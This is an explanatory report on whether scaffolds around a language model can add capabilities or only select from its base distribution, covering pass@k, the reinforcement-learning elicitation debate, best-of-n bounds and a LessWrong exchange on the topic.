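# Can scaffolding give a language model capabilities it does not already have?

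## What a scaffold is and what the dispute is about

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns probabilities to what could come next. A scaffold is an ordinary computer program around such a model. It calls the model, usually many times, carries text from one call to the next, and may connect the model to a search engine or to a machine that runs code. A chat assistant that searches the web has a scaffold, and so does an agent that works on a software project for hours. The network's weights, which are the numbers set during training, stay the same throughout.

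People who work on AI safety disagree about how much such a program can add to a model's capabilities. Some think it only helps a model give its better answers more often, so a model that cannot do research will not do it inside a scaffold either. Others think intermediate steps and outside tools let the combined system do things the model alone could not.

The dispute affects how models should be tested for dangerous abilities. AISafety.info, an introductory website on AI safety, warns that users will inevitably try to make a released model more powerful by scaffolding it, so testers should test the most it can do before release. Testers can learn much of what they need by drawing many answers from the bare model if scaffolds only select among such answers, but this method can miss a danger if scaffolds add capabilities.

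### From a prompt to many possible answers

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. One run of the network, a forward pass, takes in the prompt and produces a score $z_i$ for every token $i$ in that vocabulary. A standard function, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The number $T$, the temperature, is a setting that the developer or user picks. The surrounding software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. It goes on until the model produces an end marker or the text reaches a length limit. The probability of a whole answer $y = (y_1, \dots, y_m)$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product, with one factor for each token:

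$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{m} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Suppose a model is asked how many prime numbers lie between 100 and 130. The answer is six (101, 103, 107, 109, 113 and 127), though a model could wrongly include 119, which looks prime but equals 7 × 17. Suppose also that the model writes out the list and then the count, that each number is a single token, and that the correct token has a probability of 0.88 at each of these seven points. The probability that the whole text is correct is then $0.88^7$, or about 0.41. The 0.88 is invented, but the same calculation works with other probabilities.

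In the other 59% of cases, at least one draw is wrong. For example, the draw after 113 might produce 119. The network then computes its next probabilities from a text that contains 119, so it will probably continue to 127 and count seven. Nothing in the procedure goes back to correct the error.

Because of that random draw, the same prompt can give different answers. Different texts can also end in the same answer. A list that includes 119 and leaves out 127 also comes to six, so the probability of the answer "6" is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that end in it. A model's base distribution is the set of probabilities of its possible answers when it is asked once, without a scaffold.

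Lowering the temperature shifts probability towards the tokens with the highest scores, and at zero the software always takes the top token. This makes the output repeatable, or nearly so, but not necessarily correct. If 119 has the top score after 113, the model makes the same mistake on every run.

In this report, "base model" means whatever fixed model the scaffold calls. That includes chat models, which are further trained to follow instructions, and reasoning models, which are further trained to write out a long chain of thought (intermediate text that the model produces and then reads back) before they answer. Many researchers use "base model" only for a model that has had no training after pretraining, the long first phase in which it learns to predict text. The term here for such a model is "pretrained-only".

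### A program that calls the model

AISafety.info describes "scaffolding" as a fuzzy term. Its working definition is code around a language model that augments the model's capabilities, and a footnote more precisely defines a scaffold as any structure that calls a language model as a subroutine. The definition normally excludes changes to the model's internals, such as fine-tuning (further training of the weights) or activation steering (changing the network's internal signals while it runs).

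In outline, every scaffold runs the same loop. It holds some state $s$, which at the start is just the user's question. It builds a prompt from the state, draws a reply from the model and updates the state:

$$y_t \sim P(\,\cdot \mid \text{prompt}(s_t)), \qquad s_{t+1} = \text{update}(s_t, y_t, o_t)$$

The model supplies $P$, and a programmer wrote "prompt" and "update". The term $o_t$ is any outside input during the step, such as a web page or the output of a program, and in many scaffolds it is always empty. After some number of rounds, the scaffold reads a final answer from the state. The question about primes can go through this loop in at least five ways.

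The simplest scaffold samples several answers and selects one. The program sends the same question in five independent calls and gets back perhaps 7, 6, 6, 5 and 6. It can return the most common answer, or it can use a scorer to rank the five texts and keep the highest, a method called best-of-n. With the invented figures, the chance that at least one of the five texts is entirely correct is $1 - 0.59^5$, about 93%. The program still has to select a correct text, and a scorer that wrongly classifies 119 as prime may choose an incorrect one.

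Self-checking adds a different kind of call, in which the program pastes a finished list into a fresh prompt and instructs the model to try dividing each entry by 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11, which is enough for any number below 130. If the reply lists 7 as a divisor of 119, the program discards the list and draws another. The model serves as its own verifier, and its verdict can also be wrong because it too is a random draw.

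A scaffold for iterative refinement would keep the faulty list and revise it. It puts the list and the criticism into one prompt and has the model rewrite the list. It then criticises the new version in the same way, and repeats the process until a round turns up no fault or the program reaches its limit. A good rewrite removes 119 and keeps the six primes, but a bad one might also remove a prime such as 113.

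Search with stored state works on partial lists. The program saves the list from 101 to 113 and draws several candidates for the next entry. If these include 119 and 127, the program has the model test each one, abandons the branch with 119 and continues from 127. If that branch fails later, the program can return to the saved list. The program can also count the entries at the end, since the model might miscount them.

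Retrieval and tool use add text to the prompt that the model did not write. The scaffold might fetch a table of primes and paste it into the prompt, or run code the model wrote and put the output in the next prompt. One of AISafety.info's examples is Voyager, a system in which GPT-4 played Minecraft through a programming interface and got as far as making diamond pickaxes from scratch. In 2023, people considered this very hard for an AI that had not been explicitly trained to do it.

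Each of these programs can return 6 more reliably than a single call, but the model does a different share of the work in each. When the program only samples and selects, the model writes every correct list in full. When it searches, a programmer has already split the problem into one test per number and written the code that counts. When it runs code, the model writes a short program and a processor does the division. Whether the scaffold gave the model an ability depends partly on how much of the result one credits to the model. People who argue about scaffolds in general also often have different kinds in mind.

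Some people initially thought that progress in scaffolding would be almost trivial and might even lead to general intelligence in language models. According to AISafety.info, this did not happen as they had hoped: a simple scaffold provides most of the value in most applications, specialised scaffolds have done impressive things in narrow areas, and nobody knows what the limits are.

### The exchange on LessWrong

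The dispute sharpened in the comments on a short post by Jeremy Gillen on LessWrong, a forum used by many AI safety researchers. Gillen had once believed that language models with a little fine-tuning could serve as safe superhuman helpers because they did not seem to pursue goals, but he now thought this was a mistake. He argued that a system able to do useful superhuman work has to choose its actions because of the outcomes they lead to, which means it has goals.

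A commenter replied that the superhuman level might not matter much, because it could be enough to safely get a lot of human-level safety research from AI. The commenter thought that scaffolds like Sakana's AI Scientist, with likely improvements, could probably do this, and asked whether Gillen disagreed because he expected such systems to become dangerous before they reached human level at safety research, or because he expected them never to reach it.

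Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, built the AI Scientist to automate the entire process of research. NISO's *Sakana's AI Scientist Creates a Stir!* (2024), a notice from an American standards body, dates the detailed announcement to 13 August 2024. Astral Codex Ten's *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI* describes how the system works. People give it a computer program, it prompts itself for hypotheses about that program, a coding module tests them, and a language model writes up the results as a scientific paper.

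That makes it a mixture of several of the kinds above and a fair test case, though the early papers were poor. According to Astral Codex Ten, experts who read them found them trivial and badly reasoned, with occasional fabrications. In the thread under Gillen's post, one participant dismissed the system as vaporware. Another was surprised that it worked as well as it did, having guessed that connecting all the components reliably would require better base models.

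The system has since had some success. In *All of Bogdan Ionut Cirstea's Comments + Replies*, Cirstea later pointed to a Sakana paper that had passed human peer review for a conference workshop, and was told in reply that the paper was of very low quality. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026), who describe the system in *Nature*, call the workshop standard substantially lower but still non-trivial. Such a success is evidence for scaffolds only to the extent that the base model stayed the same.

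Gillen's answer to the commenter was mostly about goals. The user dxu addressed the other possibility, that such systems might never reach human level, in a comment collected on the forum page *All of dxu's Comments + Replies*. According to dxu, a model has some base distribution over the quality of its outputs, and a scaffold is a more sophisticated way of sampling from it, roughly comparable to best-of-n. On this view, a scaffold can draw out only abilities that the base model "in some strong sense" already has, so it will not close the gap if the models are strongly subhuman at research.

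The claim made an exception for scaffolding in amounts so large that a complexity theorist, someone who studies how much computation problems require, would consider them unreasonable. So dxu's claim was about what scaffolds can do with a tolerable amount of computation, and it is compatible with the fact that enough random draws would eventually produce almost any text.

Bogdan Ionut Cirstea called the claim very unlikely if taken strictly, because chain of thought is known to increase the expressive power of transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* proves this increase and shows that its size depends on how much intermediate text the model writes. Cirstea also expected Sakana's agent to do quite a bit worse without the semantic search it used to compare its ideas with existing work.

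In response, dxu made a concession on each point but kept the main thesis. dxu explained that the "base distribution" was always meant to include chain of thought, because nearly every scaffolding project uses it. dxu also agreed that going from a fixed amount of computation per answer to an amount that grows with the number of steps produces a qualitatively different distribution, but called this a "one-time trick" that had already been applied to the output dxu found unimpressive.

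The verdict was the same for loading the prompt with research that humans have done. dxu observes in a footnote that, in the extreme case, one could paste a complete solution to the AI alignment problem into the prompt and then ask the model to solve the problem, but almost all the relevant thinking would have happened before the model received the prompt.

dxu recognized that this might look like making exceptions one by one, but argued that the hard parts of research, coming up with hypotheses worth testing and working out what the results mean, depend on a researcher's taste, which papers seldom convey. Cirstea replied that almost all research improves on or recombines what is already in the literature, and that easy retrieval and many quick attempts might make up for a lack of taste. Both presented these views as intuitions, and neither offered a measurement that would decide between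 them.

The claim is now narrower than its first wording: if a model already reasons step by step and has the relevant papers in its prompt, further scaffolding would not lift it from strongly subhuman to human-level research. When weighing the quality of "base models", Cirstea brought up Claude-3.5, a chat model, so the two were not discussing pretrained-only networks. With a reasoning model, the chain of thought that dxu conceded is part of the base model from the start, and the argument concerns only what a scaffold adds to that.

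The phrase "in some strong sense" is still undefined. A model that lists the primes correctly in two runs out of five plainly has the ability somewhere in its distribution. So does a model that succeeds once in ten billion runs, but its ability is of no practical use because that many runs would cost too much.

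## What it means for a model to have a capability already

People who say that a model "already has" a capability can mean at least five things. Some mean that it usually succeeds in a single answer. Others mean that it succeeds at least once in a practical number of answers, which researchers measure with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ independent answers is correct. A much weaker meaning is that the right answer has a probability above zero. Some people also count whatever the model can do after light fine-tuning on a few examples. Finally, people can mean that the model can do every step of a task, even if it can't do the whole task.

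### Three test cases

Suppose someone picks a six-digit code at random and never publishes it. A model's probabilities for the million possible codes add up to at most one, so its average chance of naming the right one is at most one in a million, however good the model is.

Suppose a task has 20 steps, the model gets each one right half the time, and a single wrong step ruins the result. The chance of success is $0.5^{20}$, which is also about one in a million.

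The last case is multiplying two 20-digit numbers by the school method, which takes 400 single-digit multiplications. If the model writes out its working, gets each of these right 99% of the time and makes no other mistakes, it gets the right answer about 1.8% of the time ($0.99^{400}$). The 50% and 99% figures are hypothetical.

| Standard | Six-digit code | 20-step task | Long multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
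| Success in one answer | 0.0001% | 0.0001% | 1.8% |
| At least one success in 256 answers | 0.03% | 0.02% | 99% |
| Probability above zero | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Success after light fine-tuning | Only if the examples contain the code | Possible | Possible |
| Success at each step | 10% per digit, the same as chance | 50% | 99% |

The model has almost the same chance of guessing the code as of completing the 20-step task, but nobody would say that it knows the code, and many would say that it can partly do the task. Its 10% chance of getting each digit right is no better than a ten-sided die's, whereas a 50% chance of getting each step right is far better than chance if a step can go wrong in thousands of ways. With a reliable check after each step, the model would need about 40 draws on average to complete the task. A lock that confirmed each digit separately would make the code similarly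 easy to find, in 60 tries or fewer, but then everything the model learned about the code would come from the lock.

How many answers someone can afford depends on the price and on what success is worth. At a hypothetical \$10 per million tokens, a million answers of 1,000 tokens each would cost \$10,000. A laboratory might well pay that for an important proof, but it would also need a way to find the one correct answer among the million, and pass@k assumes it already has one.

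### Why a probability above zero is not enough

The softmax function never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so every finite text has a positive probability. If a correct proof of a famous conjecture fits within the length limit, the model can produce it, along with every incorrect proof of the same length.

If a model has a capability whenever its probability of producing the right text is above zero, then someone typing tokens at random can already do any task whose answer fits on a page. Choosing each token uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 produces a given 500-token text with probability $100{,}000^{-500}$, or $10^{-2500}$, which is above zero.

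Many systems exclude the least likely tokens before sampling, which gives some texts a probability of exactly zero. But this cut-off is a setting in the sampling software, and changing it does not teach the network anything. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) concede in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that, with an astronomical number of attempts, even picking tokens uniformly at random would produce a correct line of reasoning.

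Pass@k has the same weakness when $k$ is very large. If one answer succeeds with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k,$$

and this approaches 1 for any $p$ above zero. Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, give an example in which the limit is not even far away. They gave a model with 7 billion parameters (7B for short) a set of probability problems whose test answers took only 30 different values. Within 8,192 attempts per problem, the model had solved them all. Blind guessing among the 30 values would solve any one of these problems with 99.9% probability after 200 attempts.

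### What each standard does to the claim about scaffolds

Whether dxu's claim about scaffolds is true depends on what standard we substitute for "in some strong sense". If a probability above zero is enough, the claim is trivially true, because any text a scaffold returns already had a positive probability in a single call. No experiment could then count against the claim, and it would be just as true of a scaffold built around the random typist.

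If having a capability means usually succeeding in one answer, the claim that scaffolding cannot add capabilities is false. The model in the primes example did not usually succeed with one call, but it did with five calls and a perfect scorer.

If capability is defined by pass@k, the claim is open. This is probably the closest reading of what dxu meant, since dxu made an exception for unreasonable amounts of computation. On this reading, the claim is that a scaffold will not solve problems that would remain unsolved if the same amount of computation were spent on independent answers. The 20-step task is a possible counterexample if something can check the steps, but experiments are needed to find out whether research contains many tasks like it. The claim is also open if capability is defined by light fine-tuning, because a scaffold and a short training run could each bring out things that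 the other misses.

If a model has a capability whenever it can do every step, the answer depends on how small the steps can be. Any computer program breaks down into elementary logical operations, so a model that can evaluate one such operation can do every step of every program, and the claim becomes trivial again. The claim is open only if the steps are fairly large and the model has to choose and order them itself. dxu considers choosing and ordering the steps to be the hard part of research.

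### Right answers from guessing

Even with a modest $k$, a correct answer may be a lucky guess. In *Keep Guessing?* (Findings of NAACL 2025), Yona, Honovich and colleagues measured how much of the gain from repeated sampling could come from luck. They started from a result by Brown and colleagues, who found that Pythia-160M, a very small model, solved 0.27% of competition mathematics problems in one attempt and 57% in 10,000 attempts. That gain could reflect a great deal of hidden mathematical ability, or it could come from lucky guesses.

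Yona and colleagues compared such models with a list of the $k$ most common answers in the training part of the dataset, using the same list as guesses for every problem. On 128 problems, all the Pythia models did worse than the list. The list has an advantage because its $k$ guesses are all different, while a model often repeats itself. But they also read ten solutions in which Pythia-12B, the largest of these models, had reached the right answer, and the reasoning was wrong in nine of them. In one, the model derived $10 = 4x$ and concluded that $x = 5$, which happened to be the correct answer.

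A stronger model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, solved 97% of the problems in 1,000 attempts, compared with 73% for the list. A mixture of ten answers from the model and 990 from the list solved 91%, so ten answers from the model were enough to get most of its advantage over guessing.

These results depend on the kind of answer. Many competition problems have a small whole number as their solution, which a list of common answers can include, but such a list would be useless for writing a long computer program that has to pass a set of tests. The results also depend on the model. Brown and colleagues checked 105 correct solutions by Llama-3-8B-Instruct to easier school problems and found valid reasoning in over 90% of them. A high pass@k is therefore good evidence of an ability only when guessing would have scored much lower.

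### Light fine-tuning as a test

Sampling can also miss an ability. In the 20-step task, a short training run that raised the success rate per step from 50% to 97% would raise the success rate for the whole task from one in a million to 54%. If a few examples are enough for this, most of the ability seems to have been in the weights already, rather than learned from the examples.

*Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) applied this idea to mathematical and logical reasoning by fine-tuning three sizes of the same chat model, Qwen2.5-Instruct, on as few as 29 reasoning traces (long worked solutions) from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. The version with 32 billion parameters recovered substantial reasoning performance. The 1.5B and 7B versions gained little or got worse, although they became better at predicting the text of traces they had not trained on. Apparently they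 learned what such reasoning looks like but not how to reach more correct answers.

The experimenters also trained the 32B model with a rank-1 LoRA, a very small add-on to the frozen weights with 0.03% as many trainable parameters. They did this to check whether the large model had improved simply because it had more parameters in which to store the lesson, and they still got substantial improvements. They cautiously conclude that general reasoning may already be partly latent in larger models.

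This fine-tuning test works only if the training examples exclude the answers being tested. A model fine-tuned on the six-digit code will repeat it, which shows that the model can memorise. If it is fine-tuned on 29 other codes instead, it will be no better at producing the original code than before. A failure is also hard to interpret, because different examples or a longer run might have worked. There is also no agreed point at which training stops being light and starts adding capabilities.

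### The dispute about reinforcement learning

Much of the evidence on pass@k comes from a debate about training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks them, and training makes the correct ones more likely and the incorrect ones less likely. Developers use this method to produce reasoning models. Yue and colleagues asked whether it teaches new reasoning or only makes the model more often produce reasoning it was already capable of.

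"Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?" treats pass@k at large $k$, the share of problems a model solves at least once in $k$ answers, as the boundary of what the model can solve. It compares models before and after reinforcement learning, using up to 1,024 answers per problem in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models were ahead with one answer per problem, but the starting models caught up somewhere in the tens or hundreds of answers and then overtook them. On Minerva, a benchmark with many physics problems, a 32B starting model was about 9 percentage points ahead of its trained version at $k = 128$. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American mathematics contest, a 7B starting model solved 23 at least once, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

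Yue and colleagues concluded that the trained models' reasoning was already present in the starting models and that training had narrowed it. By contrast, fine-tuning on a stronger model's reasoning raised pass@k at every $k$. They also tried to rule out lucky guesses by reading solutions to problems that the starting model rarely got right. For 24 of 25 school problems and 5 of 6 contest problems, at least one solution had sound reasoning.

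Some of the paper's results support its conclusion less clearly. In a comparison of six training algorithms on the same 7B model, all six trained versions had slightly higher pass@256 than the starting model on MATH500, a benchmark from outside the training data (96.4% to 97.4%, against 96.2%). On held-out problems from the same source as the training data, three were slightly ahead and three behind. The loss became clear only with longer training. With one algorithm, pass@256 on these held-out problems fell from 69.1% to 63.9%, while the success rate for single answers rose from 10.2% to 28.3%.

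Critics mostly attacked the measure. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted an answer as correct only if its reasoning was correct too. By this measure, a trained 32B model stayed ahead of its starting model on AIME 2024 and 2025 up to 1,024 attempts. The advantage was less clear on two easier benchmarks, and there was none on Minerva. There was too much reasoning for people to judge, so they used a language model. They ran it several times on each solution and checked some of its verdicts by hand, but it could still be wrong. Even so, this is better evidence than a handful of hand-read contest problems.

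Dragoi and colleagues asked instead how often a model solves each problem. Averaged over five kinds of mathematics problem, their starting model solved 14.9% of problems in at least a fifth of its attempts, but only 1.1% in at least four fifths of them. After one common form of reinforcement learning, the 1.1% rose to 12.0%. By this measure the training added a lot, but it mostly made the model more reliable, and Yue and colleagues had never denied that it did so.

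Pass@k can also fall overall even when a model has learned to solve new problems. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, point out that if a model solves a problem in one of eight attempts, its estimated pass@256 is already $1-(7/8)^{256}$, which is practically 1. Further training on that problem cannot raise pass@256, but it still makes the model's answers less varied, so the model stops solving some other problems that needed an unusual answer. In their own run, some problems that the starting model had failed 256 times became solvable early on, but a larger number went from solvable to unsolved. When they trained only on problems the model had not yet solved, pass@256 rose above the starting model's on difficult benchmarks.

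Later experiments have found larger gains when training included new information. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary reinforcement learning lowered pass@256 by an average of 0.5 percentage points across five models. If every attempt at a problem fails, all attempts get the same reward, so training has no basis for favoring one over another. Cai and colleagues therefore added a few worked solutions from a teacher model to problems at the edge of what each model could solve, and pass@256 rose by 9.8 points. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) similarly argues that when reinforcement learning creates a capability, the capability should be attributed to the whole system of rewards, search, interaction and new information.

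The results for models that use tools are more favourable to reinforcement learning, but not by much. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested a search agent on 100 questions in which the second search depends on the result of the first. With 64 attempts per question, the trained agent solved 81 questions and the starting agent 77, with five gained and one lost. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur 22% of the time. The paper also defines the boundary as what an agent can solve with unlimited attempts, but tests only 64. Under untruncated sampling, that definition includes every question with a written answer. *KARL* (2026), which studies another search agent, reports that the trained model's average best score in two attempts beat the starting model's in sixteen. That is a large gain in efficiency,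 but sixteen attempts are too few to show that the starting model could not have reached the same score with more.

*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) shows how easily small samples mislead. Yang compared 20 released models with their starting models, which were themselves reasoning models, at eight attempts per problem. Problems that only the trained model solved added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four test sets. Yang then checked 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, by resampling or reading, and just 3.5% of these wins held up. A pass@k figure also means little without the permitted length of each attempt. On one selection of problems, trained models scored 68% and their starting models 44% with a limit of about 4,000 tokens, but the starting models reached 80% with 64,000.

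Taken together, this work supports a weaker conclusion than Yue and colleagues drew. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems mostly makes models more reliable, and sometimes adds a little that had not appeared in 256 attempts. Pass@k is a fairly good way to show that a model has a capability, if guessing is hard and both $k$ and the permitted length are stated. It is a poor way to show that a model lacks one, because a model that solves a problem in 1.2% of its answers will still fail 256 times in a row about once in twenty.

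Researchers still draw stronger conclusions than that from failure. *The Flexibility Trap* (2026) treats consistent failure over a vast number of attempts as a sign that a problem is beyond a model's reasoning boundary. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) objects that the model may have all the ingredients and lack only the combination, which further training can sometimes supply. In the 20-step task, a model that gets each step right half the time would still fail all 256 attempts 99.98% of the time, so the interpretation in *The Flexibility Trap* could be far off.

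## The argument that scaffolds only select from what the model already says

In the thread under Gillen's post, dxu gave a reason to think scaffolds cannot add capabilities. When a model checks and responds to its own output, an early mistake is less likely to spread, so good results become more common. But dxu compared this to best-of-$n$, in which the average quality of the chosen answer rises only with the logarithm of $n$, the number of answers sampled.

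dxu did not set the argument out formally, but it can be reconstructed as four premises and a conclusion:

1. Every word of a scaffold's output comes from the base model.
2. A scaffold can therefore only reweight the model's answers, which means making some more likely and others less likely.
3. Reweighting with $n$ calls is no stronger than best-of-n with a perfect scorer.
4. The gains from best-of-n grow with the logarithm of $n$.
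5. Closing a large gap in ability therefore takes an infeasible number of calls.

The first premise is close to true for scaffolds without tools, and false for those that paste in web pages or program output. The second is true but nearly trivial, because the model gives every text a probability above zero, so every possible distribution over texts is a reweighting of the model's own. The argument therefore depends on the last three steps, which limit how much reweighting $n$ calls can achieve.

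### How much n draws can raise the chance of an answer

Suppose a scaffold sends the same prompt $x$ in $n$ independent calls and returns one of the replies. Let $p$ be the probability that a single call produces the answer $y$. The scaffold can return $y$ only if at least one of the $n$ calls produced it, and the chance of that is pass@n. Therefore

$$P(\text{scaffold returns } y) \;\le\; 1-(1-p)^n \;\le\; np.$$

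The last step holds because the probability that at least one of $n$ events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. The same bound applies when there are several correct answers, if $p$ is their total probability.

The bound holds however the scaffold chooses, whether by majority vote, a trained scorer or a panel of experts. *Majority of the Bests* (2025) describes a more elaborate rule, which forms many random subsets of the $n$ answers, keeps the highest-scoring answer in each subset and returns the answer kept most often. This may make better use of an unreliable scorer, but it still returns one of the $n$ answers, so it cannot exceed the bound.

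For best-of-n, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, give the exact probabilities. Let $F(y)$ be the chance that one draw scores no higher than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ the chance that it scores strictly lower. If no two answers have the same score, best-of-n returns $y$ when all $n$ draws score at most as high as $y$ and at least one of them is $y$ itself:

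$$\pi^{(n)}(y) = F(y)^n - F^-(y)^n.$$

The difference between $F(y)$ and $F^-(y)$ is $p$, so the right-hand side factors into $p$ times a sum of $n$ terms, each at most 1. This gives the $np$ bound again. The sum also shows how the change in probability depends on an answer's rank. With ten draws, a rare answer at the top of the ranking becomes about ten times as likely, while one in the middle becomes about fifty times less likely.

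In the primes example, five draws with $p = 0.41$ give a bound of 2.05, which rules out nothing because no probability exceeds 1. The bound matters when $p$ is tiny. If the model gives the right answer once in a million attempts, 1,000 calls have at most a 0.1% chance of including a right answer, and an even chance takes about 693,000 calls. At a hypothetical one cent per answer, those calls would cost about \$7,000. If the model is right once in a trillion attempts, an even chance would cost about \$7 billion.

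While $np$ is small, doubling the number of calls almost doubles the chance of success, so the returns up to this point are not logarithmic.

### How far selection moves the whole distribution

Researchers often want to know how much selection changes the distribution as a whole. They usually measure this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of $\ln\big(\pi^{(n)}(y)/\pi(y)\big)$ over the answers that best-of-n returns, where $\pi$ is the base distribution. Since this ratio is never more than $n$, the divergence is never more than $\ln n$. A slightly tighter bound is

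$$D_{\text{KL}} \;\le\; \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

To see where it comes from, give every possible answer a percentile $u$ between 0 and 1 according to its score. If there are no ties and each answer is very unlikely on its own, the percentile of a single draw is uniform, and the best of $n$ draws has density $n u^{n-1}$. The divergence is then

$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \ln\!\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\, du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

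which is about 1.4 for 10 draws, 3.6 for 100 and 5.9 for 1,000.

Several earlier papers had treated this formula as an equality. Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound, and gave an example in which it is far too high. If a model has two possible answers, one good and one bad, and gives each half the time, best-of-n returns the bad one with probability $1/2^n$. As $n$ increases, the true divergence levels off at $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, but the formula keeps growing. The formula is accurate when the model is unlikely to produce the same answer twice in $n$ draws, which is usually true for long texts but often not for short final answers such as "6".

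People who align models with best-of-n want a small divergence because it suggests that the model's existing abilities have survived. A small divergence also limits improvement. If the scores of a model's answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, then any reweighting with divergence $D$ raises the average score by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2D}$. With 1,000 draws, the divergence of best-of-n is at most 5.9, which limits the gain to 3.4 standard deviations. Best-of-n achieves 3.2, so a cleverer reweighting with the same divergence could do only slightly better. This supports the third premise fairly strongly, provided that the scaffold only reweights the model's answers and stays within that divergence.

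Beirami and colleagues also show that best-of-n beats a single fresh draw at most $n/(n+1)$ of the time, because among $n+1$ independent draws without ties, each is equally likely to be the best. With 100 draws the win rate is 99%, but the winner could be only slightly better than the single draw.

### What grows with the logarithm

How far the best answer scores above the average depends on the upper tail of the score distribution, which describes how quickly very good answers become rare. The table shows the expected score of the best answer for four distributions, in standard deviations above the average of a single draw.

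| Distribution of scores | 10 draws | 100 draws | 1,000 draws | 1,000,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (has a maximum) | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Normal | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 4.9 |
| Exponential | 1.9 | 4.2 | 6.5 | 13.4 |
| Heavy-tailed (Pareto, exponent 3) | 1.7 | 5.5 | 13.9 | 155 |

For a normal distribution, the expected best score grows roughly as $\sqrt{2\ln n}$ standard deviations, which is slower than the logarithm. This simple formula is too high for realistic $n$, and gives 3.7 instead of 3.2 at 1,000 draws. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) uses a standard correction, under which the best score typically falls near

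$$\mu + \sigma\left(\sqrt{2\ln n} - \frac{\ln\ln n + \ln 4\pi}{2\sqrt{2\ln n}}\right).$$

At 1,000 draws, the formula gives 3.1 standard deviations. In the paper's simulations, which ran 10,000 trials for each $n$, the theory behind the formula fitted well from about 32 draws.

For an exponential distribution, the expected best score in $n$ draws is the average score multiplied by $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots + \tfrac1n$, which is about $\ln n + 0.58$. Each tenfold increase in the number of draws therefore adds about 2.3 standard deviations. *Efficient Algorithms for Extreme Bandits* (2022), which studies how to find the largest value among several random sources, gives the same logarithmic rate for exponential tails in general.

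A Pareto distribution has a heavy tail, in which the chance of exceeding a high score $s$ falls only as a power of $s$, here $s^{-3}$. The expected best score from $n$ draws then grows as the cube root of $n$, so 1,000 times as many draws raise it about tenfold.

These examples cover most of the possibilities. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) uses a classical result that the maximum of many draws, suitably rescaled, can approach only three types of distribution. Normal and exponential scores lead to the first type, heavy-tailed scores lead to the second, and scores with an upper limit lead to the third.

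There is also a short proof that logarithmic growth is the most one can get unless the tail is heavy. Let $S$ be the score of one draw and $M_n$ the best of $n$. For any $t > 0$,

$$e^{t\,E[M_n]} \;\le\; E\big[e^{tM_n}\big] \;\le\; n\,E\big[e^{tS}\big], \qquad \text{so} \qquad E[M_n] \;\le\; \frac{\ln n + \ln E[e^{tS}]}{t}.$$

The first step is Jensen's inequality, and the second holds because the largest of $n$ positive numbers is no larger than their sum. If $E[e^{tS}]$ is finite for some positive $t$, the expected best score grows at most logarithmically with $n$. If $S$ has a heavy upper tail, $E[e^{tS}]$ is infinite for every positive $t$, so the proof gives no finite bound.

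So dxu's "logarithmic" is right for scores with an exponential tail, but it overestimates the gains for normal scores and underestimates them for heavy-tailed ones. The growth rate also depends on how one measures quality. If a score $S$ is exponential, then $e^{S/3}$ has the heavy tail in the table. Both scores rank the answers identically, so best-of-n picks the same answer with either, but its gains are logarithmic in $n$ when measured by $S$ and grow as a power of $n$ when measured by $e^{S/3}$. Someone who grades research papers from 1 to 10 could see hardly any improvement after the first hundred drafts, while someone who counts citations could see a lot from the same drafts.

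There is one unit in which the logarithm is always correct. Taking logarithms of the $np$ bound gives

$$\ln P(\text{scaffold returns } y) - \ln p \;\le\; \ln n,$$

so $n$ draws can raise the log-probability of an answer by at most $\ln n$, whatever the tail and whatever the scale. I.e. ten draws can make an answer at most ten times as likely. This is a real limit on selection, but it is much less gloomy than it sounds when the answer was not very unlikely to begin with.

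In the comment, dxu also claims that the variance falls about as fast as the mean rises, and that the distribution becomes negatively skewed, so that most of the remaining variation is on the low side. The skew is negative if scores have a maximum, as in the uniform case. With normal scores, the standard deviation does fall, from 1 for a single draw to 0.43 for the best of 100, but the skew is positive, so unusually good results remain more common than equally extreme bad ones. With exponential scores, the spread grows slightly.

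### How many calls would be infeasible

The argument's conclusion depends on how far the model's average output falls below the standard required. Suppose the quality of a model's research papers is normally distributed. If a paper of human standard is 3 standard deviations above the model's average, the model would need about 740 attempts to expect one that good. It would need 32,000 attempts at 4 standard deviations, 3.5 million at 5 and a billion at 6. At \$10 per attempt, the total would be \$7,400 for 3 standard deviations and \$10 billion for 6, not counting the cost of finding the good paper among the rest.

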